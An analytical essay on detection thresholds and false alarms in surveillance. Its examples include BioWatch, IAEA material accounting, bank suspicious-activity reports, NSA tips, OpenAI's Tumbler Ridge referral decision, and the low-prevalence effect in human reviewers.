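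When granite sets off a radiation monitor, it is in one sense an innocent match, because the monitor detects radiation that is really there. But granite emits a different mix of radiation energies from weapons material, so a better instrument can tell them apart. An order for smallpox DNA, however, has the same sequence whether it comes from NIST or from a terrorist. Better sensors can therefore help only where harmless and dangerous things differ in something a sensor can measure.

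Nuisance alarms may be hard to reduce. The Department of Homeland Security planned to cut them by 99%, partly by changing alarm settings and partly by buying better monitors. In 2022, GAO reported that replacement monitors had raised more nuisance alarms in tests than the programme had planned for.

BioWatch, which the same department started in 2003, samples the air of more than 30 American cities for biological weapons. Workers collect filters from the samplers, and laboratories test them for the genetic signatures of certain microbes. Collection and testing together take 12 to 36 hours. The system produced 149 false positives between 2003 and 2014, according to a GAO audit reported by WGCU News (2015). That is roughly one per city every two and a half years, a very low rate for a detector. But none of the alarms came from a real attack, so the system's precision was zero. The Los Angeles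 Times' *U.S. system to detect bioterrorism can’t be counted on, government watchdog finds* (2015) described exasperated public health officials.

The newspaper blamed the system's inability to tell harmless germs from lethal ones. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, described two separate problems. Some target microbes have close genetic relatives in soil and water, and a test may mistake a relative for the target. Some targets also live there naturally. A test that detects one of these is correct, and the detection counts as a false positive only because nobody released the microbe.

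A more specific genetic test can fix the first problem but not the second. To fix the second, the programme must know how much of the microbe a city's air normally contains. The National Academies describe efforts to check the tests against collections of related and background organisms. These checks cover only organisms that someone has already found, much as SecureDNA's filter works only for DNA that someone has already deposited.

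GAO's *Biosurveillance* (2015) focused more on missed attacks than on false alarms. The department had never set performance requirements for BioWatch. Nobody can release live anthrax in a city to test the samplers, so testers relied on sealed chambers and harmless substitutes. After twelve years, the programme had a fair record of its false alarms but no reliable figure for its detection rate.

### Coincidences among many attributes

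An agency watching small laboratories would probably combine several signs, perhaps hundreds, such as purchases, electricity use, job advertisements and shipping records. It might flag any laboratory that matched enough of them. How well requiring many matches protects against false alarms depends on how the rule chooses them.

Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, imagines a city of one million innocent people and a system that checks 1,000 attributes of each. An innocent person has a 0.5% chance of matching any given attribute. The chance of matching 15 attributes chosen in advance is 0.005^15, or about 3 in 10^35, which will never happen. But if the system flags anyone who matches any 15 of the 1,000, there are about 7 × 10^32 possible sets of 15, which cancel out nearly all of the improbability.

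The average innocent person matches 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 attributes. If the attributes are independent, the number of matches closely follows the Poisson distribution, the standard formula for counts of rare events, so that

P(15 or more matches) = 1 − Σ e^(−5) × 5^j / j!, summed over j from 0 to 14

This is about 0.0226%, which gives 226 false alerts in the city.

Pollanen concludes that beyond a critical scale neither a different threshold nor a better algorithm can prevent this failure. That is too strong. With the same formula, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 cuts the expected number of false alerts from 226 to less than one. The higher threshold may miss more real targets, of course, and the paper does not model in any detail how many attributes a real target would match. What the formula does show is how sensitive such a system is to its design:

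| Attributes checked | Matches needed | Average matches per innocent person | False alerts per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000, independent | 15 | 5 | 226 |
| 1,000, independent | 20 | 5 | 0.3 |
| 2,000, independent | 15 | 10 | 83,000 |
| 2,000, independent | 24 | 10 | 120 |
| 1,000, in 200 groups of five that always match together | 15 | 5 | 80,000 |

Collecting more data can make the system worse. Suppose a dangerous project matches 20 of the original 1,000 attributes on average, against a threshold of 15. The agency then adds 1,000 attributes unrelated to danger. Everyone gains about five chance matches, so the project now averages 25. But the agency has to raise the threshold to 24 to keep false alerts below their old level, which shrinks the project's margin from five matches to one. Attributes help only if dangerous projects match them more often than harmless ones do, and a simple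 count of matches gives useless attributes the same weight as useful ones.

Pollanen also works out how long a system lasts if its data keep growing and nobody adjusts the threshold. A border system starts with 100 attributes, each with a 1% chance of an innocent match, adds 50% more every year and flags anyone with five or more matches. Even on its first day, it would flag about 3,700 of every million innocent travellers. By Pollanen's formula it fails after four years, by which time it would be flagging more than half of them.

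The last row of the table shows how correlated attributes make coincidental matches more common. A laboratory that studies viruses is also likely to buy cell cultures, own a safety cabinet, hire virologists and pay for hazardous waste collection. If attributes come in groups of five that always match together, the average innocent unit still has five matches, but it needs only three matching groups to reach 15, and false alerts rise about 350-fold. An analyst who treats those 15 matches as independent evidence counts each of three facts five times.

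Real attributes are seldom perfectly correlated, so the true effect lies somewhere between the first row and the last. Pollanen offers a heuristic for estimating it. For example, if a person's movements stay similar for about a month at a time, a year of daily location records contains only about six independent observations.

To test real attributes, Pollanen checked the census records of 30,162 Americans against 15 indicators, such as being self-employed, foreign-born or married. The average person matched 2.43 of them. A rule that flagged anyone with at least six matches caught 5.9% of people, compared with the 3.7% that the Poisson formula predicts. This gap probably understates the effect of correlation, because the formula assumes that each match is rare, yet 48% of the people were married. The variance of the match count was 2.95, but would have been about 1.8 if the indicators had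 been independent.

The census records also show that applying the same threshold to everyone affects groups very unequally. Asian and Pacific Islander men matched 3.68 indicators on average, the most of any group. They made up 2% of the people but 17% of those flagged at a threshold of eight. That 17% is only about 16 people, so the exact share means little, but it follows from the formula that a moderate difference in average matches becomes a large difference in flagging rates at a high threshold. Laboratories that leave the most records, perhaps large universities with public purchasing and many job advertisements, would similarly have more chances to match and would raise more than their share of false alarms.

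The census data contained no targets, so the exercise cannot measure such a system's detection rate or precision. It also used 15 common traits instead of 1,000 rare ones, and traits such as being married do not indicate danger. Pollanen acknowledges having no data from working surveillance systems, which are usually secret or proprietary. The figure of 226 therefore reflects one set of assumptions. Before a monitoring agency could trust a count of its chosen signs, it would have to measure how often they occur together in harmless laboratories.

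## Where to set the alarm threshold

In Pollanen's imaginary city, raising the threshold from 15 matches to 20 removed nearly all the false alerts, but the number of targets missed as a result is unknown. To estimate that number, an agency needs to know the typical scores of dangerous units as well as harmless ones.

### Two overlapping bell curves

Suppose the agency gives every laboratory a suspicion score. The scores of harmless laboratories form a bell curve, or normal distribution, with most scores near the average and very few far from it. The scores of dangerous laboratories form a second bell curve of the same width, with a higher average. The *separation*, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, the usual measure of a curve's width. Where the curves overlap, a score could come from either kind of laboratory.

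The *threshold* is the score above which the agency flags a laboratory. Let z be its distance above the harmless average in standard deviations, and let Φ(x) be the share of a bell curve that lies below a point x standard deviations above its average. Then

false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(z)

detection rate = Φ(d′ − z)

A threshold at z = 2.33 flags 1% of harmless laboratories and, if d′ is 3, 75% of dangerous ones. Raising the threshold to z = 3.09 cuts the false-alarm rate to 0.1%, but the detection rate drops to 46% because the average dangerous laboratory now scores just below the threshold.

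The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold. Changing the threshold only moves the agency along this curve. To reduce both misses and false alarms, the agency needs a greater separation (a higher d′), which means a different curve. The National Research Council's two polygraph settings both correspond to a d′ of about 1.8, so the one that failed fewer honest employees did so only by missing more spies.

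AUROC is the area under this curve. For two bell curves of equal width, it equals Φ(d′/√2), which is 0.983 when d′ is 3 and 0.921 when d′ is 2. A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most rare targets, because nearly all of the area comes from false-alarm rates far too high to use in searching for them. At a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, a detector with a d′ of 3 catches 10% of targets, and one with a d′ of 2 catches about 1%.

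### What 1,000 alarms a year can catch

An agency's *alarm budget* is the number of alarms its investigators can handle in a year. If the budget is 1,000, the false-alarm rate can be at most about 1,000 divided by the number of units, because almost all alarms are false. This limit determines z, and the formula then gives the detection rate.

| Units watched | False-alarm rate allowed | z | Detection if d′ = 2 | Detection if d′ = 3 | Detection if d′ = 4 |
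|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3.09 | 14% | 46% | 82% |
| 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 | 4% | 24% | 61% |
| 100 million | 1 in 100,000 | 4.26 | 1% | 10% | 40% |

With d′ at 3, the agency would find about five of ten dangerous laboratories among a million units, but only one of ten among a hundred million. Smaller units also tend to look more alike from outside. If shrinking them lowers d′ from 3 to 2, the detection rate for a hundred million units falls to about 1%, and the agency would have a roughly 90% chance of missing all ten laboratories.

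The detector in the running example has a d′ of 3.6. If it were limited to 1,000 alarms instead of 10,000, it would catch 70% of targets among a million units instead of 90%. With the same 1,000 alarms among a hundred million units, it would catch 26%. Nobody has measured d′ for secret weapons projects in small laboratories, so the table's value of 3 is an assumption, and the table is more useful for comparing rows and columns than for any single figure.

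Adding investigators helps much less than improving d′, the separation between targets and other units. Only the ratio of budget to units matters, so ten times the budget only offsets a tenfold increase in units. With d′ at 3, catching 90% of targets would take about 43,000 alarms a year for a million units and 4.3 million for a hundred million. To catch 90% on a budget of 1,000 alarms a year, the agency needs a d′ of 4.4 for a million units, 5.0 for ten million and 5.5 for a hundred million, so each tenfold increase in units requires only about 0.6 more.

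### When the tails are fatter

These results depend on the far end of the harmless curve, where real data often don't fit a bell curve. In a true bell curve, only 1 unit in 100,000 scores more than 4.26 standard deviations above average. In real populations, the share is usually larger.

Innocent matches are one reason. Suppose that 1 harmless laboratory in 1,000 does legitimate work that looks exactly like a weapons project, so its scores have the same distribution as those of dangerous projects. With d′ at 3 and the same budget, the detection rate falls from 46% to 40% for a million units, from 24% to 9% for ten million and from 10% to 1% for a hundred million. A hundred million units include 100,000 innocent matches, and any threshold flags the same share of these matches as of the dangerous projects. A budget of 1,000 covers 1% of the matches, so the detector can catch at most 1% of the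 dangerous projects, however well it separates them from all other units.

Fat tails in the harmless scores lower the detection rate even without a distinct group of look-alikes. If harmless scores follow Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a common model for data with occasional extremes, the detection rate is about 6% for a million units and nearly zero for ten million. This assumes the same standard deviation as before and normally distributed scores for the dangerous units.

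The agency would catch more dangerous projects if some of them scored much higher than the rest. If a fifth are so careless that they score six standard deviations above the harmless average, the detection rate when monitoring a hundred million units rises from 10% to 27%, but most of the projects caught would be the careless ones.

Ordinary tests of a detector reveal little about the tails of its score curves. The detector of hijacked AI agents with an AUROC of 0.879 should have a d′ of about 1.65 if its scores follow bell curves. The formula then predicts that it catches 79% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 20%, close to the roughly 80% that the researchers measured. But a 20% false-alarm rate puts the threshold near the middle of the harmless curve, so this match is little evidence about the tail. By the rule of three, showing that a detector's false-alarm rate is below 1 in 100,000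 takes about 300,000 harmless cases with no false alarms.

### Two rules for choosing a threshold

In 1933 the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proposed fixing a tolerable false-alarm rate and then choosing the test that detects the largest share of dangerous cases at that rate. They proved that the best test flags the cases with the highest likelihood ratios, where the ratio is the probability of the evidence if the case is dangerous divided by its probability if the case is harmless. An agency that can investigate only a fixed number of alarms does roughly this when it ranks all its units and investigates the top thousand, and it doesn't need to know the base rate to do so.

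Physicists use the same rule when they design instruments to look for hidden reactors, which give off particles called neutrinos. In *SNIF* (2010), a proposal for such an instrument, the detector reports a reactor when the count of events exceeds the expected background b by more than

k × √(b + σ²)

where σ is the uncertainty in the background and k follows from the tolerated false-alarm rate. Suppose the designers expect 100 background events, give or take 10. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, k is 1.645 and the instrument needs about 23 extra events to raise an alarm. At 1 in 1,000 it needs about 44. If they knew the background exactly, the first figure would fall to 16, so ignorance about what is normal makes real targets harder to detect.

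A very strict false-alarm rate can leave a detector nearly useless. *Networked Decision Making for Poisson Processes* (2012) set the threshold for a network of radiation sensors so that the probability of a false alarm was below one in a million. It used cautious mathematical bounds to guarantee this, and the resulting probability of detection was impractically small.

The other classical rule weighs the cost of each error. Flag a unit when

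likelihood ratio > (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss) × (1 − b) / b

where b is now the base rate. This is Nesse's rule for panic in another form. Suppose that missing a dangerous laboratory is 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm, and that d′ is 3. For a million laboratories, the best threshold then depends on how many dangerous ones the agency expects.

| Dangerous laboratories expected | Likelihood ratio needed | Detection rate | False alarms |
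|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 99% | 232,000 |
| 10 | 1 | 93% | 67,000 |
| 1 | 10 | 77% | 11,700 |
| 0.1 (a one-in-ten chance that there is one) | 100 | 49% | 1,200 |

Any of the four rows could be a reasonable guess for a kind of project that nobody has yet found, but the number of innocent laboratories to investigate varies almost two-hundredfold among them. Estimates of the harm are just as uncertain, and a tenfold error in the harm moves the threshold exactly as far as a tenfold error in the base rate. People who disagree about how many dangerous projects exist can therefore use the rule to see how much of their disagreement about the threshold comes from that, but the rule can't settle their dispute.

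Fixing the false-alarm rate only appears to avoid the problem. With d′ at 3, a false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 puts the threshold at a likelihood ratio of 118. An agency that thought this threshold ideal and a miss 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm would be acting as though the million laboratories had about a one-in-twelve chance of including a dangerous one. If it actually expected ten dangerous ones, one more check at the threshold would be worth about 118 times its cost, which is a strong argument for a bigger budget.

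### How nuclear inspectors set their error rates

Nuclear inspectors can choose both error rates in advance, because they know what they are looking for and where it should be. A plant that handles plutonium or uranium as powder or liquid can't account for every gram. Inspectors therefore compare the operator's books with the stock that the operator measures. In its safeguards glossary, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines the difference as *material unaccounted for*, or MUF:

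MUF = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

Measurement error alone will make MUF differ from zero. The inspectors estimate the standard deviation of MUF, σMUF, and test whether error could explain the difference. They look for the loss of a *significant quantity*, roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium.

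The bell curves apply almost literally to material balances, which scatter around zero when nothing has been diverted and around the missing amount when something has. Here d′ is the missing amount divided by σMUF. For irradiated fuel, the IAEA aims for at least 90% confidence of detecting the diversion of 8 kg of plutonium within 90 days, according to *Antineutrino reactor safeguards* (2013). *A Neutrino Detector Design for Safeguarding Small Modular Reactors* (2023) describes the IAEA's false-alarm goals as generally small and sets limits of 5% false alarms and 10% misses for its own design.

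Achieving both those rates requires a d′ of 2.9, so to detect 8 kg of missing plutonium, σMUF must be no more than 2.7 kg. The IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of about 1% when a plutonium reprocessing plant closes its material balance, compared with 0.2% at a uranium enrichment plant. At 1%, what inspectors can detect depends on how much plutonium the plant handles between two stock-takings.

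| Plutonium in the balance | σMUF | d′ for a loss of 8 kg | Detection at 5% false alarms | Detection with the threshold at 3σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 kg | 2.5 kg | 3.2 | 94% | 58% |
| 800 kg | 8 kg | 1.0 | 26% | 2% |
| 8,000 kg | 80 kg | 0.1 | 6% | 0.2% |

In the last row the test is hardly better than chance. The IAEA acknowledges that detection is unlikely where σMUF is large, and it supplements the accounts with seals, cameras and other monitoring. Bigger plants are therefore harder to check through their accounts, although bigger sites are easier to find. Reactors show the same pattern. *Detection of Anomalous Reactor Activity Using Antineutrino Count Rate Evolution* (2010) calculated that a neutrino detector could detect a net loss of 73 kg of plutonium within 90 days with 95% probability and 5% false positives, but 73 kg is nine significant quantities.

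The agency also works backwards from a tolerated probability of missing a diversion when it decides how many containers to measure. Its formula is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where N is the number of containers, β is the tolerated probability of a miss and D is the smallest number of containers that a thief would have to empty to collect a significant quantity. Suppose a store has 1,000 cans with half a kilogram of plutonium in each. A thief would need 16 of them, so inspectors who accept a 10% chance of a miss need to measure only 135. This works because the thief has to leave many defects. If the same formula is applied to a single hidden laboratory among a million, D is 1 and the inspectors have to visit 900,000.

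False alarms at nuclear facilities remain manageable because there are few facilities. *Neutrino-based safeguards of CANDU spent fuel using superconducting detectors* (2023) gives the average time between false alarms as the measurement time divided by the false-alarm probability. A monthly test with a 5% false-alarm probability therefore gives one false alarm per facility every 20 months. If all of the more than 700 facilities ran this test, there would be about 35 false alarms a month, compared with 50,000 for a million laboratories. Nuclear operators have also declared their facilities, keep the required accounts and expect inspectors, so an alarm usually leads first to questions and new measurements at a site that inspectors already have a right to enter.

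None of this applies to undeclared plants. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) takes the roughly 90% target for detecting diversions and infers a miss rate of about 10% for undeclared enrichment. That miss rate is too low, because the target describes how thoroughly inspectors mean to check material they know about, and a state that builds a secret enrichment plant leaves it out of the accounts.

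### OpenAI and the Tumbler Ridge shooting

Companies that run AI chatbots monitor far more units than the nuclear inspectors do, and they have no measurable quantity, like the inspectors' 8 kg of missing material, on which to base an alarm. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a series of thresholds for ChatGPT accounts. Software flags possible violations, trained staff read the flagged conversations in context, and a limited number of cases get a deeper investigation. The company can ban a user at its discretion, but it notifies the police only if it sees an imminent and credible risk of harm to others.

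In June 2025, a user in British Columbia spent several days describing scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. OpenAI's software flagged the account and staff reviewed it. About a dozen employees discussed the case, and some urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account without telling anyone outside the company.

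On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, most of them at a secondary school, and then died by suicide. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that about 25 others were injured. After the police released the user's name, OpenAI discovered that the user had opened a second account. It was still unclear in September whether OpenAI's systems had ever flagged the second account, according to Vennavally-Rao's *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026).

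OpenAI's vice president of global policy explained why the company had not referred the account in a letter to Canada's AI minister on February 26 (O'Leary, 2026). The company had not identified "credible and imminent planning" from what it could see in June 2025. It had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, means and timing. Mental health and behavioural experts now helped with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would have referred the account under the new criteria. The company also promised to reassess the thresholds of its automated systems periodically.

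The software had therefore flagged the first account, and a more sensitive detector would have changed nothing. The miss came at the last threshold, which was defined in words. A phrase like "credible and imminent" doesn't set a false-alarm rate or a detection rate, and people can interpret it differently. The Next Web (2026) reported that reviewers saw signs of an imminent risk, while the leadership applied what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold".

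OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised in April for not alerting the police (Daily Hive, *B.C. wants to sue OpenAI in aftermath of Tumbler Ridge*, 2026). On September 21, British Columbia announced that it had sued the company in a federal court in San Francisco. The province alleges that the review team recommended a referral and that the leadership refused (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026). No court has tested these allegations. OpenAI said it remained committed to working with governments and the police. It had already asked the court to dismiss dozens of similar claims by victims and families, arguing that the cases belonged in British Columbia.

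On October 30, OpenAI disclosed that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) points out that the company gave no number of users or conversations, no breakdown by country, no outcomes and no figure for any earlier quarter. Outsiders cannot calculate the false-alarm rate without the number of harmless accounts, or the precision without the outcomes. The detection rate would also require a count of violent users whom the company did not refer, which OpenAI itself may not have. The company has promised a first safety report in early 2027 but has not said which figures it will include.

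For comparison, OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026, around 300 times as many per quarter. The content in those cases can itself be illegal, whereas a referral over violence depends on predicting what someone will do.

### Lower or higher?

One argument for a lower threshold is that a missed attack does more harm than a needless call to the police. British Columbia argues in its lawsuit that a single call to the police could have prevented the killings. By the cost rule, a call is worthwhile even when the probability of an attack is small, and in this case OpenAI had already done the review. There is also the question of who should set the threshold. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told reporters that such incidents show the risk of letting AI companies regulate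 themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). Reporting customers embarrasses the company, but most of the harm from a missed attack falls on strangers. The B.C. government (2026) has asked for Canada-wide standards with clear reporting thresholds.

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Canadian law professor Michael Geist argues against a duty to report users to the police. If the standard for reporting is too low, he writes, innocent users could face police investigations or worse. He also expects the duty to push companies into closer surveillance, and sees no clear reason why it would apply to chatbots but not extend to e-mails, text messages and stored documents. He would require companies to publish their standards and yearly totals of what they report, and would change the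 standards only if the published information suggested they were too strict.

A referral can also have far more serious consequences than a telephone call. One of the two cases OpenAI offered as evidence of its referrals' value concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son and attack police officers. The authorities held him for 54 days before releasing him with an electronic bracelet, Rijo reported, and his lawyer denies that he is guilty. He may have been a real danger, but if he was not, a false alarm led to his detention. False alarms can also harm people who have no say in the threshold, such as customers of a Sacramento utility where the threshold for reporting high electricity use to the police fell over the years.

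The deaths at Tumbler Ridge are known, but nobody can list the people whom a lower threshold would have needlessly referred to the police. Any threshold that spares most innocent people will sometimes miss a dangerous person. With ten dangerous users and a detection rate of 90%, the chance of at least one miss is 65%. Judging OpenAI's old threshold would require knowing how many other accounts looked equally worrying in June 2025. Referring them all would have been an easy decision if there were ten, but 10,000 referrals would have been more than twelve times as many as OpenAI now makes in a year.

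A single miss can still expose a bad criterion. Someone planning an attack has no reason to tell a chatbot the target, means and timing, so a rule that required all three would miss many attackers. Dropping that requirement and asking behavioural experts about hard cases may have helped OpenAI tell dangerous users from harmless ones. Or these changes may only have lowered the threshold, so that OpenAI now refers more of both to the police. OpenAI could show which happened by publishing how many accounts its staff reviewed, and what happened to the people it referred, before and after the change.

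## What investigating the alarms costs

Someone has to investigate every alarm that passes the threshold. The agency in the running example gets 10,000 alarms a year. If each takes 20 hours to check and an investigator works 1,800 hours a year, the checks take 200,000 hours, or the work of about 111 full-time investigators. They find nine dangerous laboratories a year, so finding each one takes about 12 years of one person's work.

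| Units watched | Alarms a year | Investigators needed | Years of work per dangerous project found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 10,000 | 111 | 12 |
| 10 million | 100,000 | 1,111 | 123 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 11,111 | 1,235 |

The 20 hours is an assumption, but it can be roughly checked against data from banks. American banks must report suspicious transactions to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury. A survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, found that each report takes 21.41 hours on average, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. FinCEN's estimate was 1.98 hours. The institute has an interest in a high figure, and the two figures may not cover the same work.

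A first look at an alarm takes much less time than a full investigation. *Getting to Effectiveness*, a Bank Policy Institute survey of 19 banks, found that the banks employed over 14,000 people on these duties and reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017. Even if those people had done nothing else, they would have spent an average of only about 1.6 hours on each alert. A monitoring agency could also start with a quick look. If a one-hour look cleared nine alarms in ten and only the rest got the full 20 hours, the agency would need 17 investigators instead of 111. But this works only if the quick look doesn't also clear the dangerous laboratories.

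### Backlogs

With 100 investigators instead of 111, the agency could clear only 9,000 of the 10,000 alarms that arrived each year, so the backlog would grow by 1,000 a year. After five years, a new alarm would wait almost seven months, whether it came from a dangerous laboratory or a harmless one.

Having just enough staff is also risky. In the standard queueing model, where alarms arrive at random, the average wait is less than

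1 / (alarms cleared per year at full capacity − alarms arriving per year)

With 112 investigators, the agency could clear 10,080 alarms a year, and the average wait would be under five days. But its spare capacity would be only 80 alarms a year, so if a scare brought in 1,000 extra alarms, clearing them would take more than 12 years. With 120 investigators, it would take 15 months.

An agency that can't investigate every alarm can choose which to check first. Suppose it has 11 investigators, enough for about 1,000 alarms a year. They will reach about one of the nine dangerous laboratories each year if they take alarms in order of arrival, but about seven if they start with the highest scores, which amounts to raising the threshold until the detector catches 70% of targets. The low-scoring alarms are then never investigated, so it would be more honest not to count them as alarms.

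### What happens to banks' suspicious activity reports

Banks run one of the largest alarm systems in the world. Their software raises alerts, their staff review them, and cases that still look suspicious go to FinCEN as suspicious activity reports. FinCEN received 4.8 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million in 2022, according to its *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Thomson Reuters puts the 2025 total at just over 4.1 million, so the figure depends on how the reports are counted.

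In the Bank Policy Institute's survey, 16 million alerts led to about 640,000 reports, or one for every 25. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. At those rates, there was roughly one inquiry per 600 alerts. This understates how much investigators use the reports, because they can search FinCEN's database without contacting the bank. They and other authorised users ran nearly 64 million searches in 2025.

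Banks also file a currency transaction report whenever a customer moves more than $10,000 in cash in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. FinCEN received 21.5 million of these reports in 2025. The Government Accountability Office's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) measured how often anyone opens them.

| What was measured | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious activity reports that led to an inquiry to the bank, 2017 | median 4% | Bank Policy Institute |
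| Currency transaction reports that law enforcement opened in FinCEN's portal, 2014–2023 | 5.4% | GAO |
| Criminal investigations by the tax authority (IRS) that began with a bank filing, 2025 | 11.7% | FinCEN |
| New IRS criminal investigations whose main subject had a filing on record, 2025 | 88.6% | FinCEN |
| Active FBI investigations of international terrorism with a link to a filing, 2025 | 15.1% | FinCEN |

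The top two rows are shares of reports and the other three are shares of investigations, so the two groups can't be compared directly. If police open a thousand cases and find a useful report for nearly all of them, millions of other reports may still go unread.

FinCEN does not publish the number of investigations that began with a report. In *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations*, Anthony (2026) estimated the number of such IRS investigations by applying FinCEN's percentages to the average number of cases in earlier years. Anthony, who works at the Cato Institute and wants to abolish the reporting law, presents 275 as the total for all bank filings, but the arithmetic gives 275 for suspicious activity reports alone and about 310 for all filings. Either way, fewer than one suspicious activity report in 17,000 started an IRS investigation. The IRS is one of 464 agencies with access to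 FinCEN's search tool, so the share that started an investigation at any agency must be higher, but nobody has published it.

The reports therefore seem to work better as records to search than as alarms. An investigator who already has a suspect will often find something useful on file, but someone looking for an unknown weapons project has no name to search for and must rely on the alarms.

Banks also have reasons to send too many reports. A bank that misses a money launderer risks a fine, while the burden of a needless report falls mostly on the people who read it. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in 2025. Orrick (2026) reported that in June 2026, two members of Congress complained to FinCEN that banks spend their compliance effort on protecting themselves from liability instead of finding crime. The two members asked FinCEN to raise the reporting thresholds. GAO calculated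 that adjusting the $10,000 cash threshold for inflation since 1972 would raise it to about $72,880 and remove at least 90% of currency transaction reports.

### Tips from the NSA and alerts from computer networks

After September 11, 2001, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, sent the FBI telephone numbers, e-mail addresses and names to investigate. Hundreds of agents had to check thousands of these tips a month, and virtually all led to dead ends or innocent Americans, according to the New York Times' *Spy Agency Data After Sept. 11 Led F.B.I. to Dead Ends* (2006). The newspaper relied on more than a dozen current and former officials, who said that the tips took agents away from more productive counterterrorism work. Field agents still joked that a new batch meant more "calls to Pizza Hut" even after the NSA began ranking its tips on a three-point scale.

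Secrecy made each tip slower to clear. The NSA often didn't explain why a number was suspicious, so agents had little to confirm or rule out. One former prosecutor told the newspaper that no trained investigator would normally have pursued such leads, but that after the attacks they had to.

In early 2006, the FBI tried to measure how many tips were significant, meaning that they helped to identify a terrorist, deport a suspected one or recruit an informant who could report on terrorists. In a sample of tips from 2001 to 2005, 1.2% met that standard. None of the tips from August 2004 to January 2006 did. The FBI's leaders still concluded, partly from the first result, that the programme was valuable, and General Michael Hayden, who had run the NSA, said it had produced information that would not otherwise have been available.

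A yield of 1.2% is about 13 times the precision of the imaginary laboratory monitor, but the FBI's standard for success was much looser than finding an active plot. If agents lost patience at that rate, investigators of small laboratories would probably lose patience sooner.

Erbacher (2022), of the US Army Research Laboratory, calculated in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* how many analysts a computer network would need to check its false alarms. The calculation uses a 2011 figure of 2.5 terabytes of incoming traffic a day, or about 120 million packets (small chunks of data) an hour. A detector that wrongly flags 0.37% of packets, a typical rate for published methods, would raise about 443,000 false alarms an hour. An analyst can check 12 an hour, so the network would need almost 37,000 analysts on every shift, or about 147,000 over four shifts.

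No organisation works like this. The calculation counts every packet separately, which inflates the result much as Schneier's trillion events did, and Erbacher accepts that the problem is smaller for detectors that judge whole sessions. The paper also cites a survey of security executives in which 37% said they received more than 10,000 alerts a month. Ten thousand a month is about 14 an hour, slightly more than one analyst can handle. The calculation is more useful for showing how accurate the detector must be. For one analyst per shift to keep up with the network's packets, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 1 in 10 million.

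### Why reviewers miss rare targets

The staffing figures are based on the assumption that investigators recognise a dangerous laboratory when they check one. Experiments on visual search suggest that people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare.

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for target objects in cluttered images that resembled airport X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the *prevalence effect*, using "prevalence" to mean the base rate. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* recounts later studies that found it in trained radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. When researchers added images of known cancers to the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, readers missed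 the cancers more than twice as often as when the same images appeared in a set with many cancers.

*Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, however, found no such increase, even among novices, perhaps because its task was fairly easy.

Reviewers may miss more dangerous cases when such cases are rare because they stop searching sooner, or because they demand stronger evidence before calling a case dangerous. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse the effect in the second way, as a shift in the reviewer's threshold. If that is right, rarity moves the reviewer along the same ROC curve towards fewer false alarms and more misses, without reducing the reviewer's ability to tell dangerous cases from harmless ones.

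Attempts to fix the problem fit this account. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven changes, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only change that helped people catch more of the rare targets was interrupting the normal work with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done. It also raised the number of false alarms.

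Airports use a related method, in which software inserts pictures of weapons into X-rays of real bags. But *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better in breast screening than having two people read each image.

Planting fake cases among the laboratory monitor's alarms would also be expensive. Only 0.09% of the alarms are real. To raise the share of dangerous-looking cases to 10%, the agency would have to add about 1,100 fakes, and checking them at 20 hours each would take another 12 investigators. Raising the share to 50% would double the workload. Inventing convincing records for a secret weapons laboratory is also much harder than pasting a gun into a picture of a suitcase. A few dozen fakes might still be worthwhile, because the agency has no other way to learn how often investigators miss a target.

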